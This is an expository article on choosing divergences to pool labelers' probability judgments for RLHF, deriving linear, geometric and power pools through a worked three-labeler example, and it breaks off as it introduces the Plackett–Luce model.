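# Choosing a divergence measure to combine labelers' probability judgments in AI alignment

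## Labelers' probability reports and how a divergence combines them

When several labelers assign probabilities to the possible answers to the same prompt, they often disagree. A developer who wants to train one model has to combine their judgments into a single target. A standard way is to choose the distribution with the smallest total divergence from the labelers' distributions, where a divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. There are many divergences, and they lead to different targets.

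Developers mostly gather such judgments for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) splits the method into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model toward answers the reward model scores highly.

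The reward model is usually the same language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, or score, for a prompt and an answer. Researchers train it by assuming, as the statisticians Bradley and Terry did in 1952 for paired comparisons, that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y₂) − r(y₁))), where r(y) is the score of answer y. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 51% if y₁ scores 0.04 higher, and 99% if y₁ scores about 4.6 higher.

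The score only approximates what people want, so a model optimized too strongly for it can give answers that score well but serve people badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training). They subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the new model's answers differ more from the copy's, and that penalty is itself a divergence.

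Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model. Relative to the reference policy, training raises the preferred answer's probability more than the rejected answer's. Lambert stresses that the method still assigns each answer a score, equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for that answer and the reference policy's.

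### What one choice per labeler loses

RLHF and DPO start from the same kind of data. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure, in which a labeler sees two answers and picks the better one. Suppose one labeler thinks the first answer is 51% likely to be better and another thinks it is 99% likely. Both pick the first answer, so the data set holds two identical rows, which DPO weights equally.

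When labelers disagree, averaging their probabilities can favor a different answer than counting their votes. Suppose three labelers are choosing between answers X and Y. Two put 51% on X, and the third puts 99% on Y. X wins the vote two to one, but the average probability favors Y by 66% to 34%.

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a strong preference produces a lopsided vote, so many plain choices on the same pair would reveal its strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) lists this among the ways RLHF picks up preference strength without asking labelers for it, but also notes that developers often observe only one outcome per comparison, which leaves a training label of 0 or 1.

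*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) adds a second objection, that comparisons don't show how much a choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the vote shares match even though the medical choice matters more. The paper proves that no training method that uses only better-or-worse comparisons can pick the most preferred model in every case. The theorem concerns one person's preferences across many prompts (the paper has the developer in mind), so it would hold even if all labelers agreed. Probability reports would not solve this problem either, because a labeler might well put 99% on the better answer in both the spelling and the medical example.

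Labelers often already mark their preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that developers usually reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength of the preference in the reward model's loss. The Llama 3 team dropped this term after seeing diminishing gains, which suggests that more detailed labels don't necessarily produce a better model.

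Whitfill and Slocum had more success asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, on more than 25,000 pairs. A model fitted to those amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model fitted to plain choices. The test favors the first model, since only that model was trained on amounts, but it does show that the amounts were not just noise. The labelers said the extra question took them roughly 6 to 10% more time.

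Asking labelers for a single choice also loses information about the other answers they find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants, and a rule that keeps only the top answer would discard the others. The paper opens with the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957 for the Federation of Malaya or 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and independent acceptances at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The result is therefore weak evidence of deep cultural disagreement, but decent evidence that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced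 choice cannot record.

### Reports instead of votes

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a richer form of feedback than an ordinary vote. N labelers see each prompt with a fixed list of K possible answers. Labeler i's report is a probability vector P_i, which consists of K nonnegative numbers, one per answer, that sum to 1. A vote is the special case with 1 on a single answer and 0 on the rest. Park and colleagues intend the numbers to show how much a labeler likes each answer, though a labeler could also use them to state a belief about which answer is correct.

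Park and colleagues propose such vectors but did not collect any. They write that developers could collect these reports without much extra burden on labelers, but they do not test this. Their experiments reuse existing data on summaries of Reddit posts. In one, they trained reward models on comparisons from the five busiest workers, with 5,373 comparisons from each. In the other, they combined three reward models, for accuracy, coverage and coherence, so they were averaging over criteria rather than people.

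Conitzer and colleagues want feedback to be natural to give, informative, and of a type that developers can train on. Reports are more informative than votes. Developers can also train on them, at least in principle. For two answers, Park and colleagues combine the reports, draw a winner at random using the combined probabilities, and pass the pair to DPO as usual. It is still an open question whether people find reports natural to give. The nearest evidence is the 6 to 10% in the money study, but its labelers compared two answers instead of spreading probability over a list.

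Three invented reports make the setting concrete. The prompt asks for something mildly dangerous, and the list has three answers.

| Labeler | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

A and B lean toward refusing, while C wants the full answer and nearly rules out refusing. A vote would go two to one for refusing, with no votes for the warning because it is nobody's first choice. The probability reports also show that no labeler strongly opposes the warning. Its lowest probability from any labeler is 0.19, compared with 0.01 for refusing and 0.10 for answering fully.

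### Divergences and metrics

Combining these reports requires a way to measure how far a candidate compromise is from each of them. A divergence D(P, q) takes two distributions over the same list and returns a number that is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. A divergence has no other requirements, but a metric, the mathematical version of everyday distance, must also be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Symmetry means that the distance from P to q equals the distance from q to P, and the triangle inequality means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

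The best-known divergence, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, meets neither. Its formula is

KL(P‖q) = Σ_a P(a) log( P(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over the answers a. With natural logarithms, KL(A‖C) is 2.78 for the example reports, while KL(C‖A) is only 1.61. Most of the first figure comes from refusing, to which A gives seventy times as much probability as C does. The formula weights the logarithm of that ratio by A's own 0.70. In the other direction the weight on the same answer is C's 0.01, and it hardly counts. The triangle inequality fails too: going from A to B and then from B to C adds up to 2.41, less than the direct 2.78.

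A divergence can be symmetric without being a metric. Squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences between two vectors, is the same in both directions, but it violates the triangle inequality. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

Neither condition is essential for combining reports. The reports are fixed and only the compromise varies, so the two arguments of D play different roles anyway. An asymmetric divergence does require a decision about which argument goes first, and papers name the two directions inconsistently. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses "forward" for the KL direction that leads to the linear pool, the weighted arithmetic average of the reports. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the same direction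 "reverse", so only the formula reliably identifies which direction is meant.

### The aggregate as the closest distribution

The problem of merging several people's probabilities is older than language models. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with a meteorologist who has to brief the governor of Florida about a hurricane while the forecasting models give 10%, 25% and 70%. Statisticians call the problem opinion pooling. One general recipe, which *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) sets out for any divergence, is to choose the distribution with the smallest weighted average divergence to or from the individual ones. Applied to labelers, it defines the aggregate q* as

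q* = the q that minimizes Σ_i w_i D(P_i, q),

where w_i is the weight of labeler i and q ranges over all probability distributions on the K answers. Park and colleagues use this rule with every labeler counted equally.

In principle the search works by trial. Take a candidate q, measure its divergence from each report, multiply by the weights and add. Then try another candidate, and stop when none gives a smaller total. Here are four candidates for the example reports, with squared Euclidean distance as D and a weight of 1 for each labeler:

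| Candidate q | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own report | 0 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| C's own report | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.82 |
| One third on each answer | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Plain average (0.437, 0.230, 0.333) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Adopting A's report gives a distribution close to A's and B's reports but far from C's. The even split has a lower total divergence. The plain average has a lower total still, and for this divergence no other distribution improves on it. Weighting each labeler by one third would reduce every total without changing their order.

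The aggregate is a probability distribution, which suits language models because they already sample their answers from one. Conitzer and colleagues think this may also be fairer, because any single fixed answer to a controversial question will leave out some relevant considerations. A developer who wants one answer can still take the most probable one, the winner.

The minimization leaves the choice of D open. Park and colleagues treat the divergence between a labeler's true opinion and the aggregate as that labeler's loss, so the smallest total loss means the greatest combined welfare. On that reading, choosing a divergence means making a claim about how much a given compromise hurts each person. For instance, squared distance and KL(q‖P_i) give C very different losses when the aggregate leaves substantial probability on refusing.

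The choice of divergence can change which answer wins. With equal weights and the same three reports, minimizing KL(P_i‖q) makes "refuse" the winner. Minimizing KL(q‖P_i) instead gives the geometric pool, in which "answer with a warning" wins although no labeler put it first. Some divergences pull the aggregate toward the highest probability any labeler gave each answer, and under those "answer fully" wins, although only C put it first.

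## The two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(P‖q) weights each disagreement by the probability P gives the answer, so swapping the two distributions changes how much each disagreement counts. The table splits each direction for labelers B and C into the contributions of the three answers, again using natural logarithms.

| Answer | Contribution to KL(B‖C) | Contribution to KL(C‖B) |
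|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.60 × log(0.60/0.01) = 2.457 | 0.01 × log(0.01/0.60) = −0.041 |
| Answer with a warning | 0.30 × log(0.30/0.19) = 0.137 | 0.19 × log(0.19/0.30) = −0.087 |
| Answer fully | 0.10 × log(0.10/0.80) = −0.208 | 0.80 × log(0.80/0.10) = 1.664 |
| Total | 2.386 | 1.536 |

Refusing supplies nearly all of KL(B‖C) and almost nothing in KL(C‖B), which comes from the full answer instead.

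Single contributions can be negative, but the total can't. For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1, so

−KL(P‖q) = Σ_a P(a) log( q(a)/P(a) ) ≤ Σ_a P(a) ( q(a)/P(a) − 1 ) = Σ_a q(a) − Σ_a P(a) = 0,

with equality only when q = P. This is Gibbs' inequality, and it settles most of what follows.

### Minimizing KL(P_i‖q) gives the linear pool

Suppose a developer wants the q that minimizes Σ_i w_i KL(P_i‖q), with weights that sum to 1. Splitting the logarithm of each ratio gives

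Σ_i w_i KL(P_i‖q) = Σ_i w_i Σ_a P_i(a) log P_i(a) − Σ_a L(a) log q(a), where L(a) = Σ_i w_i P_i(a).

The first term on the right does not contain q, so it can't affect the choice. The developer only has to make Σ_a L(a) log q(a) as large as possible. Raising any q(a) helps, but the probabilities must sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ handles that constraint by charging a price for each unit of probability:

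maximize Σ_a L(a) log q(a) − λ( Σ_a q(a) − 1 ).

Setting the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero gives L(a)/q(a) = λ, so q(a) = L(a)/λ. Because q and L both sum to 1, λ = 1 and q = L. The logarithm is concave, so this point is the only maximum.

L is the linear pool. For the example reports it is (0.437, 0.230, 0.333), so "refuse" has the highest probability. The reports affect the choice of q only through their average. Three labelers who all reported (0.437, 0.230, 0.333) would produce the same aggregate as A, B and C, so the aggregate does not show that A, B and C disagreed.

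*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey of pooling methods, describes a proof without the multiplier. The weighted average divergence equals KL(L‖q) plus a term that doesn't depend on q, and by Gibbs' inequality KL(L‖q) is smallest at q = L. Choosing any other q therefore raises the weighted average divergence by exactly KL(L‖q).

### Minimizing KL(q‖P_i) gives the geometric pool

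With the aggregate in first place, the same expansion gives

Σ_i w_i KL(q‖P_i) = Σ_a q(a) log q(a) − Σ_a q(a) log( Π_i P_i(a)^(w_i) ).

The product Π_i P_i(a)^(w_i) is the weighted geometric average of the labelers' probabilities for answer a. These averages sum to less than 1 unless all the reports agree. Call their sum Z, and let G(a) be the average for answer a divided by Z. G is then a probability distribution, the geometric pool, and substituting it gives

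Σ_i w_i KL(q‖P_i) = KL(q‖G) − log Z.

Z does not depend on q, and by Gibbs' inequality KL(q‖G) is zero at q = G and positive everywhere else, so the geometric pool is the unique minimizer. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* proves the result this way. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier instead.

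For the example reports, the geometric averages are the cube roots of the products:

- Refuse: (0.70 × 0.60 × 0.01)^(1/3) = 0.161
- Answer with a warning: (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.19)^(1/3) = 0.225
- Answer fully: (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.80)^(1/3) = 0.200

They sum to Z = 0.586. Dividing by Z gives (0.275, 0.384, 0.341), and "answer with a warning" wins. Each pool does better on its own criterion and worse on the other:

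| Aggregate | Average KL(P_i‖q) | Average KL(q‖P_i) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.319 | 0.610 |
| Geometric pool | 0.396 | 0.534 |

The gap is the same in both columns, about 0.08, because in each case it equals KL(L‖G), the divergence between the two pools.

Statisticians have known both results for some time. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* uses the asymmetry of the divergence to derive both pools from a single scoring system for aggregates. Machine-learning papers often call the linear pool a mixture and the geometric pool a product of experts, as *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) notes.

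Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, offers a way to remember which is which. In the linear pool, the reports are alternatives (A or B or C), exactly one of which is right, with the weights as their probabilities, while in the geometric pool they are constraints that must all hold at once (A and B and C). Sampling from the linear pool amounts to picking a labeler at random and then drawing an answer from that labeler's report, which social choice theorists call a random dictatorship. Sampling from the geometric pool can't be described this way, because its probabilities depend on all the labelers together.

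### Probabilities close to zero

The winner changes because C gives refusing a probability of 0.01. When q is the linear pool, refusing contributes 0.437 × log(0.437/0.01) = 1.65 to KL(q‖P_C). This is more than the whole divergence of 1.40, since the full answer's contribution is negative. In KL(P_C‖q), refusing contributes only 0.01 × log(0.01/0.437) = −0.04. A developer therefore has a strong reason to take probability away from refusing when minimizing KL(q‖P_i), but almost none when minimizing KL(P_i‖q).

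Now suppose C becomes still more certain and moves probability from refusing to the warning, which makes the report (0.001, 0.199, 0.80). For the same candidate, refusing's contribution to KL(q‖P_C) jumps from 1.65 to 2.65. Its contribution to KL(P_C‖q) shrinks to −0.006. The aggregates move accordingly:

| C's probability for refusing | "Refuse" in the linear pool | "Refuse" in the geometric pool | "Answer with a warning" in the geometric pool |
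|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43.7% | 27.5% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 43.4% | 14.9% | 45.4% |
| 0.0001 | 43.3% | 7.5% | 49.4% |
| 0 | 43.3% | 0% | 53.4% |

Each time C divides the probability of refusing by ten, the geometric average for refusing falls by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. The linear pool falls by at most a third of the decrease in C's probability, and that probability is already so small that the pool barely changes.

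The geometric pool's winner can therefore depend on a number that C may not have thought much about. If C keeps 0.80 on the full answer and divides the other 0.20 between refusing and the warning, the warning wins when C gives refusing less than 0.025, and refusing wins when C gives it more. So changing C's probability for refusing from 2% to 3% changes the winner. In the linear pool, refusing wins either way.

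Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on how seriously one takes a report of 1%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* treats this as a value judgment. Someone who pays forecasters by a logarithmic rule considers 0.01 and 0.001 quite different, while someone who uses a quadratic rule considers them nearly the same. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, defend the logarithmic view for calibrated forecasters, whose 10% events happen 10% of the time. If one such forecaster reports (0.1%, 99.9%) and another (50%, 50%), the geometric pool is roughly (3%, 97%) and the linear pool (25%, 75%). The first forecaster must have strong evidence to be calibrated at 0.1%, and the second has no evidence either way, so an aggregate near 97% is sensible.

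Their other example has the same structure as the labelers' problem. One forecaster reports (0.04%, 49.98%, 49.98%) and another (49.98%, 0.04%, 49.98%), so each has all but ruled out a different outcome. The geometric pool puts 94.6% on the third outcome, while the linear pool would put 50% there. This is a good argument for the geometric pool when the low probabilities reflect evidence. When they don't, the geometric pool can go wrong because, as Neyman and Roughgarden point out, one forecaster who gives a very low probability to what actually happens pulls down the pooled probability of that outcome. C's 0.01 may reflect a dislike of refusals rather than evidence, in which case the calibration argument doesn't apply.

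### Exact zeros

KL(q‖P_i) is infinite if q gives any probability to an answer that labeler i gives zero. The geometric pool must therefore give that answer zero probability too. Any labeler with a positive weight, however small, can thus remove an answer from the aggregate, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures* calls the veto effect. Even if 999 labelers put 99% on refusing, the pool puts zero on it if the thousandth does.

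KL(P_i‖q), by contrast, is infinite if q gives zero probability to an answer that some labeler gives positive probability, so the aggregate has to cover every answer that any labeler considers possible. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* calls this direction "zero-avoiding" and KL(q‖P_i) "zero-forcing". Under the linear pool, no labeler can veto an answer, because even a strong objection lowers the answer's probability only in proportion to that labeler's weight.

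The geometric pool is undefined when every answer gets probability zero from at least one labeler. If one labeler reports (1, 0, 0) and another (0, 1, 0), every geometric average is zero, so Z is zero and rescaling would divide zero by zero. Every candidate q has an infinite total divergence, so there is no best one. The same thing happens when three labelers each rule out a different one of three answers, even though any two of them still share an acceptable answer. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* notes that, for this reason, authors usually define the geometric pool only for reports that give every answer a positive probability.

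This restriction matters for ordinary preference data because a vote assigns probability 0 to every answer but one. The geometric pool of a set of votes is therefore undefined if any two labelers disagree, while the linear pool is the share of votes each answer received.

Developers can avoid the problem by replacing each zero with a small positive number, a step called smoothing, but the result then depends on the number they choose. Suppose C reports (0, 0.20, 0.80) and the developer moves a small amount of probability from the warning to "refuse". If the amount is 0.0001, "refuse" gets 7.5% of the geometric pool. At 0.01 it gets 27.5%, and at 0.03 it gets 35.8%, the largest share.

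Geometric pooling of votes is just as sensitive to the smoothing constant, the value that replaces each zero. Suppose two labelers vote for X, one votes for Y, and a third answer gets no votes. If the developer replaces each zero with 0.01, the geometric pool gives X 79%. With 0.0001, it gives X 95%. The linear pool gives X about two thirds in both cases. A paper that reports a geometric pool without its smoothing constant omits a value that can determine which answer wins.

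### Bregman divergences

KL belongs to a larger family, and the family shows how much of this depends on KL itself. Each Bregman divergence comes from a strictly convex function φ, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains it with a picture. Draw the plane that touches the graph of φ at the point y. Since the bowl curves upward, it lies above the plane everywhere else. The Bregman divergence from x to y is the height of the gap between the bowl and the plane at x:

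D_φ(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y)·(x − y).

Here ∇φ(y) is the gradient of φ at y, meaning its slope in each coordinate. If φ(x) = Σ_a x(a)², the formula gives the squared Euclidean distance between x and y. If φ(x) = Σ_a x(a) log x(a), it gives KL(x‖y) when x and y are probability distributions.

Putting the aggregate in second place gives the linear pool for every φ. To see why, write out the weighted average of D_φ(P_i, q). Each report appears once inside φ(P_i) and once in a term that is linear in P_i, so averaging turns the linear term into one that contains only L:

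Σ_i w_i D_φ(P_i, q) = [ Σ_i w_i φ(P_i) − φ(L) ] + D_φ(L, q).

The bracket does not contain q, and the last term is zero at q = L and positive elsewhere. So the first derivation above did not depend on any special property of logarithms. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, uses calculus to prove the same result for the additive Bregman divergences, which treat each answer separately and add up the results.

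When the aggregate is the first argument, the minimizer depends on φ. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* proves that, under a mild condition on φ, the minimizer of Σ_i w_i D_φ(q, P_i) is the distribution at which the gradient of φ equals the weighted average of its gradients at the reports, up to a constant that is the same for every answer. For squared distance the gradient is 2x(a), so the rule averages the probabilities and gives the linear pool again. For KL the gradient is log x(a) + 1, so the rule averages logarithms and gives the geometric pool.

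A third choice, φ(x) = −Σ_a log x(a), produces the Itakura–Saito divergence. The gradient of φ is −1/x(a), so the rule averages reciprocals, and C's 0.01 becomes 100, which dominates the average.

| Divergence | Aggregate in second place, D(P_i, q) | Aggregate in first place, D(q, P_i) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | (0.437, 0.230, 0.333) | (0.437, 0.230, 0.333) |
| Kullback–Leibler | (0.437, 0.230, 0.333) | (0.275, 0.384, 0.341) |
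| Itakura–Saito | (0.437, 0.230, 0.333) | (0.032, 0.715, 0.253) |

Pettigrew shows that when the aggregate is the divergence's first argument, squared Euclidean distance, up to a scaling factor, is the only additive Bregman divergence that gives the linear pool, and KL, in a generalized form, is the only one that gives the geometric average. The theorem covers credences (degrees of belief) that need not sum to 1, so the geometric average must still be rescaled to sum to 1. Squared distance is the only symmetric member of this family. When the aggregate is the second argument, every member gives the linear pool.

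### From a preferred aggregate back to a divergence

It follows that a developer who prefers the linear pool has not thereby chosen a divergence. Squared distance leads there in both directions, and so does every other Bregman divergence with the aggregate in second place. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) adds a further family with symmetric divergences, those of the kernel scores, which generalize the quadratic rule. The geometric pool has more than one source as well. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* pairs it both with KL(q‖P_i) and with the squared distance between the logarithms of the probabilities, which is symmetric. (Minimizing that distance gives the geometric average before rescaling.)

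All three divergences in the table choose the linear pool when q comes second, so the choice among them matters little if the aggregate is the only output. It matters when someone reads the divergence as a labeler's loss, as Park and colleagues do. C's loss is 3.2 times A's by squared distance, 3.4 times by KL, and 5.2 times by Itakura–Saito. A developer who defends the linear pool as a fair compromise would have to say which of these ratios measures the unfairness, since the pool is the same under all three.

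Choosing KL also doesn't determine which of the two pools to use until the developer chooses a direction. Pettigrew's argument for putting the new distribution first concerns repairing credences that do not sum to 1. The nearest repaired version is guaranteed to be more accurate than the original, whichever outcome occurs, if distance is measured by D(q, P), but not if it is measured by D(P, q). Labelers' reports already sum to 1, so this argument doesn't apply to merging them. Pettigrew describes the pairing results as extending an existing argument for a distance or a pool, without supporting either alone.

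Pettigrew does offer one argument for squared distance and the linear pool that bears directly on labelers, because it concerns how finely someone divides the possibilities. If we merge "answer with a warning" and "answer fully" into a single option, "answer", the linear pool still gives refusing 43.7%. The geometric pool's probability for refusing falls from 27.5% to 24.7%, although no labeler has changed their mind about refusing.

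## The power family of averages and its link to reward averaging

The linear pool averages the labelers' probabilities for an answer, and the geometric pool averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Both belong to a family of averages that depends on a single number, α. To compute the power mean of order α for an answer, raise each labeler's probability to the power α, take the weighted average, and raise the result to the power 1/α:

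M_α(a) = ( Σ_i w_i P_i(a)^α )^(1/α).

The means for the different answers usually don't sum to 1, so a final step divides each of them by their total:

q(a) = M_α(a) / Σ_b M_α(b).

Park and colleagues combine labelers' reports with this formula, which gives the power pool of order α. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* calls this Hölder pooling, after the Hölder mean, another name for the power mean.

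With α = 2 and the example reports, refusing gets the square root of the average of 0.49, 0.36 and 0.0001, which is 0.532. The warning gets 0.235 and the full answer 0.469. Dividing all three by their sum, 1.237, gives (0.43, 0.19, 0.38).

At α = 1 the powers leave the probabilities unchanged, so the formula gives the linear pool. At α = 0 the exponent 1/α is undefined, but the power mean approaches the weighted geometric average as α approaches 0, so the α = 0 case is defined as the geometric pool.

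### The divergence behind the power pool

The power pool also minimizes a total divergence. Park and colleagues start from the Rényi divergence, a one-parameter generalization of KL:

log( Σ_a P(a)^α q(a)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

Their variant drops the logarithm and subtracts 1 instead. For positive α it is

D_α(P_i, q) = ( Σ_a P_i(a)^α q(a)^(1−α) − 1 ) / (α − 1).

For negative α this expression comes out negative, so its sign has to be flipped. Dropping the logarithm makes the minimization easy, because each report now enters the total only through P_i(a)^α. The weighted average of those powers is M_α(a)^α, so

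Σ_i w_i D_α(P_i, q) = ( Σ_a M_α(a)^α q(a)^(1−α) − 1 ) / (α − 1).

The developer minimizes this over all q that sum to 1, again with a Lagrange multiplier. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to q(a), which is −( M_α(a)/q(a) )^α, must be the same for every answer. The ratio M_α(a)/q(a) is then also the same for every answer, so q is proportional to M_α. Rescaling M_α to sum to 1 gives the power pool. There is no other minimum, because each term in the total is a convex function of q(a).

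*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* proves the same result for the α-divergences, which differ from this variant only by a factor that depends on α. For a fixed α, this factor scales every candidate's total equally, so the best candidate stays the same.

### From the lowest probability to the highest

As α falls toward −∞, the power mean approaches the lowest probability that any labeler gave the answer. As α rises toward ∞, it approaches the highest. With equal weights, the example reports give these pools:

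| α | What the pool averages | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Takes the minimum | 0.03 | **0.63** | 0.33 |
| −1 | Reciprocals | 0.07 | **0.56** | 0.36 |
| 0 | Logarithms (geometric pool) | 0.28 | **0.38** | 0.34 |
| 1/2 | Square roots (Hellinger) | **0.40** | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1 | Probabilities (linear pool) | **0.44** | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Squares | **0.43** | 0.19 | 0.38 |
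| ∞ | Takes the maximum | 0.39 | 0.17 | **0.44** |

The warning has the highest combined probability when α is below about 0.19, refusing has the highest from there to about 3.45, and the full answer has the highest above that. Near α = 0.19, each answer has a probability of about a third.

A low α gives more weight to labelers who object to an answer. This helps the warning, whose lowest probability is 0.19, against 0.10 for the full answer and C's 0.01 for refusing. A high α gives more weight to labelers who strongly support an answer, and the full answer wins because C gives it 0.80, the highest probability in any report. C therefore has a lot of influence at both ends of the scale, and the answer that A and B prefer wins only at intermediate values of α, even though they are the majority.

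The choice of α matters here mainly because C disagrees with the others. If A and B were the only labelers, refusing would get 67% at α = −∞ and 64% at α = ∞. When all reports are identical, every α returns that report.

The pool at α = −1 resembles the Itakura–Saito aggregate with q in first place, (0.032, 0.715, 0.253), since both rules average reciprocals, but they make the result sum to 1 in different ways. The power pool inverts the averages, which are 34.4, 4.5 and 7.1, and then rescales. The Itakura–Saito rule subtracts the same number, about 3.1, from each average before inverting it. This removes more than two thirds of the warning's 4.5 but only about a tenth of refusing's 34.4, so the warning gets a larger share than in the power pool.

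When α is negative or zero (the geometric pool), one labeler can veto an answer by giving it zero probability. For any positive α, the answer survives if at least one labeler gives it some probability, so a developer can use plain votes without smoothing. The pool then gives each answer a probability proportional to its vote share raised to the power 1/α. If two labelers vote for X and one for Y, X gets 80% at α = 1/2, 67% at α = 1 and 59% at α = 2. At α = ∞ it gets 50%, because every answer with at least one vote gets the same probability.

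### The Hellinger distance at α = 1/2

At α = 1/2 the two arguments of the divergence have the same exponent, and the formula simplifies to

D_½(P, q) = Σ_a ( √P(a) − √q(a) )².

Swapping P and q does not change this sum. Half of the sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answer. Its square root, the Hellinger distance, is a true metric. For the example reports, it is 0.08 from A to B, 0.63 from B to C and 0.66 from A to C. Going from A to C through B is therefore longer than going directly, whereas with KL it was shorter.

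*Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* notes that α = 1/2 is the only symmetric member of the α-divergence family. A developer who chooses it doesn't also have to choose the direction of the divergence.

The divergence also stays finite when a labeler reports a zero. If C moves its last 1% from refusing to the warning, KL(A‖C) becomes infinite, while the squared Hellinger distance between A and C rises only from 0.44 to 0.52. In the pool at α = 1/2, refusing falls from 40% to 37% but remains the most probable response, whereas the geometric pool would give it zero probability.

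The pool at α = 1/2 averages the square roots of the labelers' probabilities, squares the result, and rescales it. Multiplying out the square gives each labeler's probability plus a term √(P_i(a) P_j(a)) for every pair of labelers. The pair terms are large only for answers that both labelers consider likely, so agreement between two labelers raises an answer's probability above what a plain average would give. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* illustrates this with three bell curves. Two are broad and close together, and the third is narrow and far away. The geometric pool moves toward the narrow curve, the linear pool spreads over all three, and the pool at α = 1/2 puts more of its probability around the two broad curves.

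The paper then uses this pool in multimodal autoencoders, models that encode several kinds of input, such as an image and its caption, into one shared code. On three benchmark data sets, the model struck a better balance between output quality and image-text consistency than models built on the linear or geometric pool. *Hölder++* (2026), a follow-up on the same kind of model, keeps α = 1/2. It also keeps equal weights, because learned weights can let a few inputs dominate.

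These results only weakly support using α = 1/2 on labelers' reports. An image and its caption describe the same object, so their encodings are partial evidence about it, and agreement between them is a sign of accuracy. Two labelers, however, may agree only because they like the same kind of answer.

### Which KL divergence belongs at α = 0

Park and colleagues pair each power pool with the divergence it minimizes in Theorem 5.2, as part of their scheme for paying labelers to report honestly. They use D_α when α is not 0 and the KL divergence when α = 0. The pairing for α = 0 depends on which direction of KL is meant.

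The family does contain KL(P_i‖q), but at α = 1. There the formula for D_α reads 0/0, so its value has to come from a limit. For α close to 1,

P_i(a)^α q(a)^(1−α) = P_i(a) ( P_i(a)/q(a) )^(α−1) ≈ P_i(a) ( 1 + (α − 1) log( P_i(a)/q(a) ) ).

Summing over the answers, subtracting 1 and dividing by α − 1 leaves KL(P_i‖q), which produces the linear pool. If the arguments keep this order at α = 0, the theorem pairs the geometric pool with a divergence whose minimizer is the linear pool. In the example reports, refusing would then win instead of the warning.

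The limit at α = 0 doesn't settle the question, because D_α shrinks to zero there for every pair of distributions with no zeros. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* uses a version with an extra factor of 1/α, which also takes care of the sign for negative α. For α close to 0,

P_i(a)^α q(a)^(1−α) ≈ q(a) ( 1 + α log( P_i(a)/q(a) ) ),

so the sum minus 1 is about −α KL(q‖P_i). Dividing by α(α − 1) gives KL(q‖P_i), the direction that yields the geometric pool. The theorem is therefore correct if its KL means KL(q‖P_i). The pooling formula doesn't need changing.

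### Pooling reports and aggregating rewards

Developers more often have a reward model for each labeler than a set of probability reports. Park and colleagues connect the two with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry assumption from pairs to longer lists. Labeler i attaches a reward R_i(a) to each answer and puts answer a first with probability

P_i(a) = e^(R_i(a)) / S_i, where S_i = Σ_b e^(R_i(b)).

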